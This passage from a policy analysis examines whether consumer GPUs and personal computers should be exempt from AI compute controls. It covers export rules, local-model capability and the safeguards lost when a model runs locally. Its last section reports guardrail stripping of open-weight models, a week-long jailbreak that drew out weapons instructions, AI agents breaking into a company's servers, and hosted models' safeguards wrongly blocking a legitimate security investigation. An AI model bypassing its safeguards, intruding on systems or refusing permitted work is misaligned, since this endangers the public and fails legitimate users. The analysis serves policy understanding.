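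Harm usually depends on whether a model reaches a fixed level of capability. A model that can help someone carry out a particular attack can do so whatever other models exist at the time, unless the victim's defences have kept up. The second reading therefore seems more important for deciding whether to exempt consumer hardware permanently, while the first is a decent reason to exempt it now.

Both readings assume that the person at home has to do the training. Sastry and colleagues compare training with enriching uranium, the slow and expensive industrial step that has made nuclear weapons possible to control, but they explain that the comparison fails once a model's weights are published. Published information about bomb design has often not been enough to make a bomb, because the builder still needs the enriched material, whereas published weights already contain the result of the expensive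 step. Anyone with moderate skill in machine learning can start from those weights, so the 3,200 years no longer matter.

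## Where consumer hardware ends and data-center hardware begins

Export controls and chip registers need a way to distinguish gaming cards from data-center chips. This is difficult because both are graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the same kind of arithmetic, and Nvidia sells closely related designs in both markets. The second premise of the argument for exclusion is that a legal test can separate them.

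A government could base such a test on any of four things:

- Intended market: the customers for whom the maker designed and advertised the chip.
- Performance: how much arithmetic one chip can do per second.
- Memory: how large a model the chip can hold, or how quickly it can read one.
- Cluster size: how much hardware an owner has connected together.

American export controls distinguish consumer from data-center hardware mainly by intended market and performance. Manufacturers have had several years to design products around the controls, so the controls' record shows how well such tests work in practice.

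### The American export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) established the current two groups of controlled chips, 3A090.a for the most powerful and 3A090.b for a range of less powerful ones.

BIS measures a chip's total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The RTX 5090 gaming card, at 419 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores about 6,700. An H100 scores about 15,800. Most AI chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so they get the same score with either.

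A second figure, performance density, is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could split one powerful chip into several small ones that each stay under the limit, and the buyer could combine them again in a server.

A data-center chip belongs to the top group if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers is outside these controls if it scores below 4,800, whatever its density. If it scores 4,800 or more, the exporter needs a licence unless it uses an exception called Notified Advanced Computing.

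Under the BIS rules in force in December 2025, an exporter who uses this exception must notify the bureau at least 25 days before shipping to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The notice must include documents showing how the maker designed and marketed the product. BIS then either lets the sale proceed or asks for a licence application. The legal news site JD Supra warns exporters not to count on approval, because BIS may require a licence even for a chip that meets every condition, depending on the quantity and the buyer.

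BIS's *License exceptions* still included filing instructions for the exception in August 2026. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) also reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China remain subject to the licence requirement wherever they operate, unless an exception is available. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had apparently made some exporters unsure of this. It extended the licence requirement worldwide, but BIS does not enforce it. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), had objected that the rule covered "mainstream computing products" for consumers as well as data centers, regardless of what buyers did with them or how many they connected.

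The market test is easy to apply because officials can start from a data sheet, and it spares gamers without requiring any measurements. It also produces odd results. Nvidia's L4, a small low-power card for servers, scores only about 1,900 but is dense enough to fall in the top group. The RTX 5080, a gaming card, scores about 3,600 and is exempt. A Chinese hospital that wanted one L4 to analyse scans would therefore need its supplier to get a licence, while an AI company could buy a room full of RTX 5080s without one.

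Manufacturers can also sell the same hardware under different descriptions. Nvidia offers its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell card in workstation and server editions, each with the same type of chip and 96 GB of memory. BIS can look beyond marketing because its test also covers what the maker designed the chip for, but that purpose is difficult to establish when one design serves both markets.

### Gaming cards made for China

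The exception has helped top gaming cards less than its wording suggests. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 both score above 4,800, so Nvidia could have notified BIS and waited. But neither card is officially available in China, as SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* reports, and Nvidia has made slower versions for Chinese customers.

The RTX 4090D was the first, and it stayed outside the controls, as PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* explained when a later rule change caused some doubt. The next generation brought the RTX 5090D and then a second version, the 5090D V2. Tech4Gamers' *China Reportedly Blocks Entry of Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2 Graphics Cards* gives the V2's advertised speed as 2,375 trillion operations per second, against 3,352 trillion for the ordinary RTX 5090. These figures are for 4-bit numbers and include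 a shortcut that doubles the speed by skipping zeros. BIS's score leaves out the shortcut and multiplies the speed by the number of bits, so the V2 scores 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4, or 4,750, which is 99% of the limit.

The original 5090D had the same score, but it was on sale for only a few months. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China* reported that new American restrictions had stopped its sale. In August 2025 Nvidia introduced the V2, with 24 GB of memory instead of 32 and a memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second (GB/s) instead of 1,792. Its arithmetic was no slower, so American officials had probably become concerned about memory.

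The V2's chip measures about 750 square millimetres, giving it a density of about 6.3. If Nvidia had sold it for data centers, it would have belonged to the top controlled group. It was exempt because it was sold as a gaming card, but many buyers did not use it as one. Chinese AI companies that could not get data-center chips installed it in racks for training and inference, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*. Wccftech's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA’s RTX 5090 D v2* mentions reports of AI firms doubling its memory to 48 GB, which would undo Nvidia's memory cut.

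Performance limits have also shaped data-center chips. BIS's 2022 rule limited a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with chips that had the same arithmetic speed but slower connections. BIS found that these were nearly as good for training and tightened the rule a year later. Nvidia then made the H20, which scores just under 2,400, where the lower controlled group begins. The H20 reads its memory at 4,000 GB/s, faster than an H100, which makes it well suited to running finished models.

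A performance test can also catch products that nobody meant to control. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes how designers of ordinary processors are adding circuits for the matrix arithmetic that AI uses. The added circuits have raised some processors' scores enough to bring them under the export controls.

The score is reliable only if the information used to calculate it is accurate. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a designer may misstate a chip's performance to the factory that makes it. The factory may have no right to inspect the design file, and another company may later package the chip into something more powerful. BIS had told factories to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors, but found that chips with fewer could also exceed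 the performance limit. It therefore moved towards criteria that a factory can check for itself, such as the manufacturing process.

In January 2026 the American government loosened its export controls on much stronger chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider licences for China case by case, rather than presume refusal, if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The change covers Nvidia's H200, a leading data-center chip with more than twice the score of the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, which isn't officially on sale in China. There are many conditions, including tests by an independent American laboratory and a cap on shipments to China at half of those to American customers.

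### A stockpile of gaming cards

How much does it matter if the line is in the wrong place? The most detailed answer is IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It seems to date from 2024, since it discusses the budget request for fiscal year 2025 and treats GPT-5 as a future model. It simulates Chinese efforts to buy as many high-end gaming cards as possible up to 2035, in three scenarios:

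- In the baseline, buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeeded and policy on consumer cards did not change much.
- With massive investment, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, because BIS would notice and respond, and used it as an upper bound.
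- With improved enforcement, they have less legal access and turn partly to smuggling.

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer graphics cards over ten years, although better policy and enforcement might cut that to about a third. The cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS estimated that data-center GPUs would be about three times faster at training large models in 2025 and about five times faster in 2035.

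IAPS concluded that such a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4, and within five years could train a model using as much computation as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 gaming cards would need about 11 weeks for GPT-5's estimated training run, if they lost no time exchanging data. But the stockpile would not keep up with the frontier, and would probably provide no more than a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips.

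The cards also have practical problems, though IAPS thought a serious engineering effort could manage them. Their software and physical shape suit a desktop better than a server. Chinese workshops were already reconditioning them by adding memory or rebuilding them in a shape that fits a data center. The licence for Nvidia's consumer driver, the software that operates the card, also prohibits use in data centers. This may discourage a company that depends on Nvidia for support, but a private contract is unlikely to deter a buyer who is trying to get around American law.

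IAPS nevertheless advised BIS to keep the market test for now. It knew of no technical definition that chip designers could not get around, but hoped BIS would eventually find one. In the meantime, it recommended that BIS monitor where gaming cards go, refuse the exception to blacklisted companies, and refuse it for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads. IAPS also wanted manufacturers to make gaming and data-center GPUs more distinct and to void the warranty on gaming cards that turn up in data centers in countries of concern.

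BIS has since moved in roughly this direction. In November 2024, the technical part of an exporter's notice covered only the performance score, the density and the marketing documents, according to BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*. By December 2025, exporters also had to give the memory bandwidth and state whether the chips were going into a cluster, how powerful the cluster would be and whether outside companies would use it. The market test still determines who may use the exception, but officials now have information on all four possible tests when they decide whether to allow a sale.

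IAPS did not anticipate that China's own government would restrict the cards. In September 2025 Chinese regulators barred the country's biggest technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). In May 2026 they reportedly stopped imports of the 5090D V2 as well. The Financial Times based that report on a document and two unnamed people, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. China's customs administration had published no formal notice at the time, but the Global Trade Alert database's *China* (2026) lists the restriction as in force.

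IAPS did identify the likely reason. It said demand for gaming cards would depend largely on whether China could make good AI chips of its own. The Next Web reports that Beijing now regards Huawei and Cambricon chips as a match for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. Smuggling, another factor in the IAPS study, continues. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, traced restricted Nvidia chips that reached China through university purchases and through resale in Southeast Asia.

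The price gap may have narrowed too. The Next Web reports that an RTX 5090 sells for $5,300 on the South Korean grey market, well over twice the official price of about $2,000. At $5,300, the card costs about a sixth of the roughly $31,000 that an H100 cost in 2025. If it is a third as fast, it gives only twice the H100's performance per dollar.

### Memory and cluster size

Memory bandwidth currently separates data-center hardware from consumer hardware fairly well. Data-center chips have expensive memory stacked right beside the processor, which gives the H200 a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. An RTX 5090 has 1,792 GB/s, a high-memory Apple Mac Studio has 819 GB/s, and a DGX Spark has 273 GB/s. A limit of 2,000 GB/s would exempt all three personal machines.

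Memory capacity is a poor way to separate consumer hardware from data-center hardware. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, while Apple has sold the Mac Studio with up to 512 GB. Film editors and engineers buy machines with large memories for work unrelated to AI, so a capacity limit would cover many of their machines. A manufacturer could avoid the limit by selling a machine with less memory that the owner can expand, much as the Chinese workshops expand gaming cards. A rule that counted only graphics memory would miss ordinary desktops with plenty of main memory, which can also run a large model, though slowly.

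A limit on cluster size doesn't require anyone to decide what a single chip is for. Examples include the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents and a little-used exception in the American regulations for low processing performance, which came with the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS caps that exception at a total score of 26.9 million a year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s or 4,000 RTX 5090s. Sellers can't see from a single sale how large a cluster will be, because the owner assembles it later and may buy parts from several shops or through several companies. These limits can also cover ordinary businesses, like the design studio with 11 desktops, unless the rule exempts them by purpose.

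The connections manufacturers provide have some influence on how easily devices can be combined. Nvidia no longer fits its gaming cards with the direct card-to-card links it once offered, so the cards have to exchange data more slowly through the computer. The DGX Spark has a fast network port that lets owners join two units to run a larger model. Owners can join Apple's desktops with ordinary Thunderbolt cables.

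### Current machines under the four tests

The table applies all four tests to machines that individuals or small offices can buy, with the H20 for comparison. The performance limit is BIS's 4,800, and the cluster limit is the draft treaty's 1,280 GB of memory. No government has a memory limit for personal computers, so the table uses 80 GB, the capacity of one H100. The figures come from the makers' specifications, except the Mac Studio's score, which is an estimate from the speed of its graphics cores because Apple publishes no comparable speed.

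| Machine | Made for data centers? | Score (limit 4,800) | Memory (limit 80 GB) | Over the cluster limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | No | 6,700, over | 32 GB, under | No |
| RTX PRO 6000, workstation edition | No, but a server edition exists | 8,000, over | 96 GB, over | No |
| DGX Spark desktop | No | 2,000, under | 128 GB, over | No |
| RTX Spark laptop | No | Probably under | Up to 128 GB, over | No |
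| Mac Studio, largest memory | No | About 900, under | 512 GB, over | No |
| Three such Mac Studios, linked | No | About 900 each, under | 512 GB each, over | Yes, by memory |
| H20 data-center chip | Yes | Just under 2,400, under | 96 GB, over | No |

The RTX Spark laptops are the newest entry. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that Nvidia and Microsoft presented the chip in May 2026 and that more than thirty models from the major laptop makers would follow in the autumn. The laptops' score is uncertain, but even Nvidia's fastest graphics chip for gaming laptops stays below 4,800, because a laptop can't power or cool a faster one.

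None of these machines gets the same answer from all four tests. The gaming card is much faster than the Mac Studio but has far less memory. If the draft treaty's memory limit covers unified memory, three linked Mac Studios exceed it while having less than 2% of the permitted computing capacity.

These disagreements are tolerable for export controls on training hardware. The market test lets through some fast gaming cards, but a buyer needs tens of thousands of them to train a model near the frontier, and BIS can require a licence for a large or suspicious order. IAPS's advice to keep the test still seems reasonable for that purpose, particularly with the added questions about bandwidth and clusters.

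Machines that can run a large finished model would be much harder to separate from consumer hardware. The Mac Studio has the lowest performance score in the table, but it can hold a larger model than any other single machine listed. A limit on memory capacity would cover it, along with laptops that people will buy for office work. The second premise is therefore reasonably sound for controlling training but weak for controlling inference, because expensive personal computers now ordinarily have the memory that a model needs.

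## What a personal machine can run

The third premise is that the models consumer hardware can run add no serious risk. How much harm a local model makes possible depends partly on how capable it is, and the machine's memory capacity and bandwidth limit its capability.

### Memory and speed

Developers give the size of a model in parameters, which for this purpose are the same as weights. The memory that the weights need is:

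*memory in bytes* = *parameters* × *bits per weight* ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 16 GB of memory, so it fits on a gaming card with 32 GB. A model with 120 billion parameters needs 60 GB, which is too much for the card but fits easily on a desktop or laptop with 128 GB. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs 1,400 GB, or about eleven 128 GB machines.

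The real figures are somewhat higher because a 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (Kang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) puts the format Kimi K3 uses at 4.25 bits per weight, so the model takes up nearly 1.5 terabytes and needs a twelfth machine. The computer also needs memory for its operating system and for the "KV cache", which holds intermediate results from the text so far and grows as the text gets longer.

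The second formula gives an upper limit on how fast the model can write:

*tokens per second* ≤ *memory bandwidth* ÷ *bytes of weights read per token*

An RTX 5090 gaming card reads 1,792 GB per second from memory. If it has to read all 16 GB of the 32-billion-parameter model for every token, it can write at most 112 tokens per second. A DGX Spark desktop reads 273 GB per second, which limits it to about 17 tokens per second with the same model and between 4 and 5 with a 120-billion-parameter model. Many people read at about 4 to 5 tokens per second, so that speed is tolerable for a short reply. But Epoch AI noted in 2025 that reasoning models could average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take more than an hour at that speed.

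The formula doesn't cover the time needed to read the user's text. Kang and colleagues explain that arithmetic speed limits this step, because the computer can process many tokens of the prompt together. At two operations per weight for each token, a 27-billion-weight model needs about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to read 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The gaming card would take just under a minute at the 100 trillion FLOP per second assumed earlier. An agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using other programs) may have to read that much several times during one job.

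### Models that use only some of their weights

Many recent models can produce a token without the computer reading all their weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a component called a router picks a few experts in each of these layers, and the computer skips the rest. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description page for the model, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, less than 4%, are used to produce each token.

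Using only some of the experts for each token saves time but not memory, since the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be in memory. The table shows the upper limits for several combinations. The fourth row assumes that a 120-billion-parameter model uses 5 billion parameters per token, roughly as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b does. Where several machines share a model, the table assumes that each holds some of the layers, that they work in turn, and that sending data between them takes no time.

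| Model at 4 bits | Machine | Weights read per token | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion, all used | RTX 5090 | 16 GB | 112 |
| 32 billion, all used | DGX Spark | 16 GB | 17 |
| 120 billion, all used | DGX Spark | 60 GB | 5 |
| 120 billion, 5 billion used | DGX Spark | 2.5 GB | 109 |
| Kimi K3, 104 billion used | 12 DGX Sparks | 52 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K3, 104 billion used | 3 Mac Studios with 512 GB | 52 GB | 16 |

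Mixture-of-experts models suit desktops and laptops with a large but fairly slow memory. Kang and colleagues ran one with 125 billion parameters, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on Apple's M5 Max, a laptop chip. With its weights stored at about 4 bits each, the model solved 94.8% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

They also measured how much accuracy a model loses in such a format, using perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. One of their 4-bit formats raised perplexity by 23% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters but by only 6% for one with 35 billion. Rounding the weights seems to reduce accuracy less in the larger models that people would most want to fit on a home computer.

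Kimi K3 is at the limit of what an individual could run. Dell lists it for a server with Nvidia's B300 data-center chips, but three Mac Studios would have just enough memory to hold it. Reducing the weights to 3.5 bits each would lower the memory needed to 1,225 GB, which is within the draft treaty's memory limit, but would make the model somewhat less accurate.

### How far behind a gaming card is

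In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for a model that runs on one gaming card to match the best model in the world. It first calculated the largest model that would fit on a card, allowing 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 7 GB for the KV cache and 2 GB for other software. The limit was about 40 billion parameters on an RTX 5090 and 28 billion on the older RTX 4090. Epoch then fitted a trend line to the scores of the best open-weight models within those limits and measured how long it lagged behind the trend line for the best models of any kind.

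The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score that includes both tests, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers. Epoch AI summarised this as a lag of 6 to 12 months.

EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, a leading hosted model, had scored 75% in December 2024.

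The limit of 40 billion parameters assumes a fairly short text of about 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, Epoch AI estimates that the KV cache grows to about 16 GB, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. However, the analysis left out models that are too big for the card's own memory. A user can run such a model more slowly by keeping part of it in the computer's main memory, and Epoch AI thought that allowing this would shorten the lag modestly.

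Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits this warning, since developers can't prepare a model for the exact questions users will ask. But users may also prefer an answer for its style, so the longer lag isn't proof of benchmark tuning.

### Small models in 2026

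Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject up to late October 2026, includes no newer analysis of consumer hardware. Other figures suggest the lag has not grown much and may have shrunk.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gives 144.9 to a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in February 2026. The first leading model at about that level was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, with a score of 144.6, so the smaller model lagged by about 11 months. This estimate is rough, because the margin of error on the smaller model's score allows a lag of anywhere from a few months to more than a year. Epoch AI also scored Alibaba's hosted version, which may differ from the one people download.

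Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at its medium and low settings on the Artificial Analysis index, and that Google's Gemma 4 31B came close behind. GPT-5 was then eight months old. At those settings, it spends less time reasoning than it can.

By August, Tunguz, an investor who writes about software, was running Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop. The model scored 52 on the same company's index, one point above GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached about that level in March, so on this measure the laptop model would be about five months behind. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* puts Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B at the top of their size class. Stored at 4 bits each, their weights take up about 14 and 17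 GB, so either model would fit on one gaming graphics card.

It's a little hard to believe that a model with 27 billion parameters is as good as one 28 times its size. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk about running models at home, Osman (2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 would be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. If the index is right, this happened much sooner. Osman may have been too cautious, or he may have meant a broader kind of capability than the index measures.

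### Open-weight models of any size

People often quote a shorter lag for open-weight models, but most of the models used to measure it are too large to run on a single gaming card. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the ECI. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

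The two lags differ mainly because the largest open-weight models contain far more knowledge and skill than a gaming card can hold. On the ECI, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, scored 8 points lower, and the Qwen model with 35 billion scored 12 points lower. The frontier has been advancing by about 14 points a year, so the 3 or 4 points between the two open models equal about three months of progress. That gap is surprisingly small given how many fewer parameters the Qwen model has, though the two models' margins of error overlap.

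Epoch AI calculated the four-month lag for open-weight models and the 6-to-12-month lag for gaming cards at different times, from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure the added lag from running a model at home. When it published the gaming-card figure in 2025, its existing estimate for open-weight models of any size was 5 to 22 months.

Kimi K3 came out after the May estimate and may have narrowed the gap. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the model rivals Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. But progress is uneven across tasks. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's furniture assembly test, which requires visual reasoning, and by six to seven months on cyber tasks.

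A lag in months is also different from a gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched a level GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, when Claude Fable 5 already had 60. The lag is more useful for estimating when a dangerous ability will reach people's own machines, and the gap for judging how much stronger the defenders' models could be by then.

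### What small models gain from large ones

Distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is one reason small models follow larger ones so closely. In its strict form, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. In practice, developers often use only the teacher's written answers, which they can collect even from a hosted model.

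The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its open-weight reasoning model R1 into smaller Qwen models, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the results. AIME and MATH are sets of math problems, and GPQA is the set of science questions mentioned above.

| Model | Memory for weights at 4 bits | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 336 GB | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
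| Student, 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Models distilled from R1 that are small enough for a phone come much closer to it on MATH than on GPQA. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about a third lower than R1, and the smallest did not do much better than random guessing among four options.

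This kind of distillation doesn't take much data or computation. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them took an estimated 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter for each token. In theory, 100 gaming cards could perform that many operations in about a day.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less computation. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. It also expects distilled models to be more closely tuned to benchmarks, and notes that OpenAI's smaller "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. A model usually also needs training by trial and error to reason well in many different settings, and training on a teacher's answers can't replace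 this.

Leading companies could slow distillation by restricting access to their best models. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an article from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argues that enforcement will make distillation slower and more expensive but won't end it. It adds that distillation doesn't explain all of the Chinese companies' success, since they also have strong researchers and considerable computing power.

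Restrictions on hosted models would not prevent a developer from using an open-weight model as a teacher, as DeepSeek did with R1. A model like Kimi K3 is too large for a gaming card, but a developer can run it in a data center just long enough to collect its answers, then use them to train a smaller model that fits.

### Equal scores on short questions, unequal results on long tasks

Most of the benchmarks above consist of separate questions with short answers. An agent that repairs a large program has to make hundreds of decisions, keep track of what it has tried, and detect its own mistakes. Small differences in reliability compound over such a task. If one model gets 99% of steps right and another 98%, and any mistake ruins the result, the first completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and the second 13%.

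In the scores that Moonshot AI published with Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 was level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA, at 91.2 against 91.0. It was well behind on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, with 13 against 40, and on AutomationBench, with 12.9 against 27.2.

Some of Moonshot AI's other results give less support to the idea that open-weight models do badly at long tasks. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, another programming test. GPT-5.5, a closed model, scored only 14 on SWE-Marathon, while Kimi K3 had the highest score, 42. Moonshot AI took GLM-5.2's SWE-Marathon score from its developer's announcement and tested the other models on a modified version of the test, so the conditions may not have been equal. Still, the results show that two models with the same score on short questions can differ by a factor of three on long tasks.

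Open-weight models have become more useful for real work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable tasks, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks as the leading closed models. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are very large, however. There is much less evidence that models of 27 to 35 billion parameters can do the same, and most of it consists of composite scores and individual users' impressions.

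Small models have another disadvantage on long tasks because they contain less knowledge. Tunguz suggests they make up for it by reasoning for longer. On a personal machine this takes time, and the longer text also uses memory that the graphics card needs for the model's weights.

A patient user can make up for some of this by trying again. If a model completes a task 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 75%. Retrying helps only when the user can tell which attempt worked, which is easy with a program that either runs or doesn't, but much harder when checking the answer takes the expertise the user wanted from the model.

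## Controls that stop working when a model runs locally

Someone who wants help with a crime might get a better answer from a hosted model than from one on a laptop, but the hosted provider could refuse the request, close the account or report the user. The risk a local model adds therefore depends partly on which of these controls still work without the provider.

### Refusals and filters

A downloaded model refuses the same requests on a laptop as on a server until somebody alters its weights. In a 2023 experiment, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent $200 altering the weights of Llama 2 Chat to reduce its refusals.

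Removing guardrails has since become much easier. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported on tests it had run with Alice, an AI safety group (reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). The journalists removed the guardrails from a newer Meta model, Llama 3.3, in less than ten minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

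The ten-minute figure applies only to Llama 3.3. The test also shows only that the models stopped refusing, not that their answers were correct or useful. The lethal dose of a well-known poison, for instance, is already in toxicology textbooks.

Most people who want an altered model don't need to spend the ten minutes making one, because they can download one. The software's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 such models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These are his own figures, and one person can account for many downloads. But CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* also reports that Hugging Face, the largest model hub, lists more than 8,000 models under a common search term for altered versions.

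Users can also weaken refusals by accident. Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a joint paper that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can damage its protections without reducing its performance, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Quantization is a form of compression, so a hobbyist who quantizes a model just to fit it on a gaming card may end up with one that refuses less.

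Sometimes prompts alone can get a model past its refusals. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week doing this to Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.6, which then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. People also use this technique, called jailbreaking, on hosted models, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently prevent it completely. But a hosted provider has other controls if the refusals fail.

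One control that stops working is the provider's filtering of requests and answers on its servers. A downloaded model usually comes without filters, and Microsoft and Nvidia tell companies that run open-weight models to supply their own. A bank has good reasons to add filters to its customer-service chatbot, but a fraudster running a model locally has no reason to add them.

Filters and refusals also block people with legitimate purposes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, to investigate. According to CBS News, the models' safeguards wrongly classified this work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead.

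### Accounts, identities and logs

Account bans, identity checks and usage logs work best together. Logs let the provider find patterns that no single request would reveal, a ban ends the user's access, and a verified identity makes it harder for the user to return under another name. The provider operates all three, though it may leave part of the identity check to a payment company.

Anthropic recently banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News points out that Anthropic could discover this partly because its models run on a closed system that it oversees.

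If the same people had used a downloaded model, Anthropic would have had no account to ban and no history to examine. Their software might have kept a record of the conversations that police could read if they seized the computer, but users can turn off or delete such records.

The Anthropic case is good evidence that a provider can detect suspicious use, but weaker evidence that a ban prevents harm. Use that "could support" weapons development may be innocent, and a banned user who does intend harm can switch to an open-weight model. In that case, the ban's effect depends on how much worse the open-weight model is at the task.

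Monitoring can also push honest customers towards local models. Anthropic keeps data from customers of its Fable 5 model for 30 days so its staff can find and stop jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this hurts its relations with customers. A law firm or hospital that cannot accept this storage might run a weaker model on its own machines.

### Incident reports, patches and withdrawal

Developers can report only the incidents they learn about. California's SB 53 provides a way to report critical safety incidents, but a developer whose model runs on other people's computers has to learn of them from victims, police, journalists or researchers. Developers may not respond even when researchers tell them about a problem. Mindgard told Moonshot AI about its jailbreak and had received no reply when CBS News published its article. Incident reporting therefore still partly works when a model runs locally,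 mostly for harm that somebody notices afterwards.

A hosted provider can patch a model for all its users by retiring the old version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish better weights, but nobody has to install them, and an attacker who already has a copy that complies with harmful requests has good reason to keep it. Microsoft and Nvidia note that even well-meaning companies may have to wait for new weights while threats change. They recommend adding filters and access limits that a company can update quickly.

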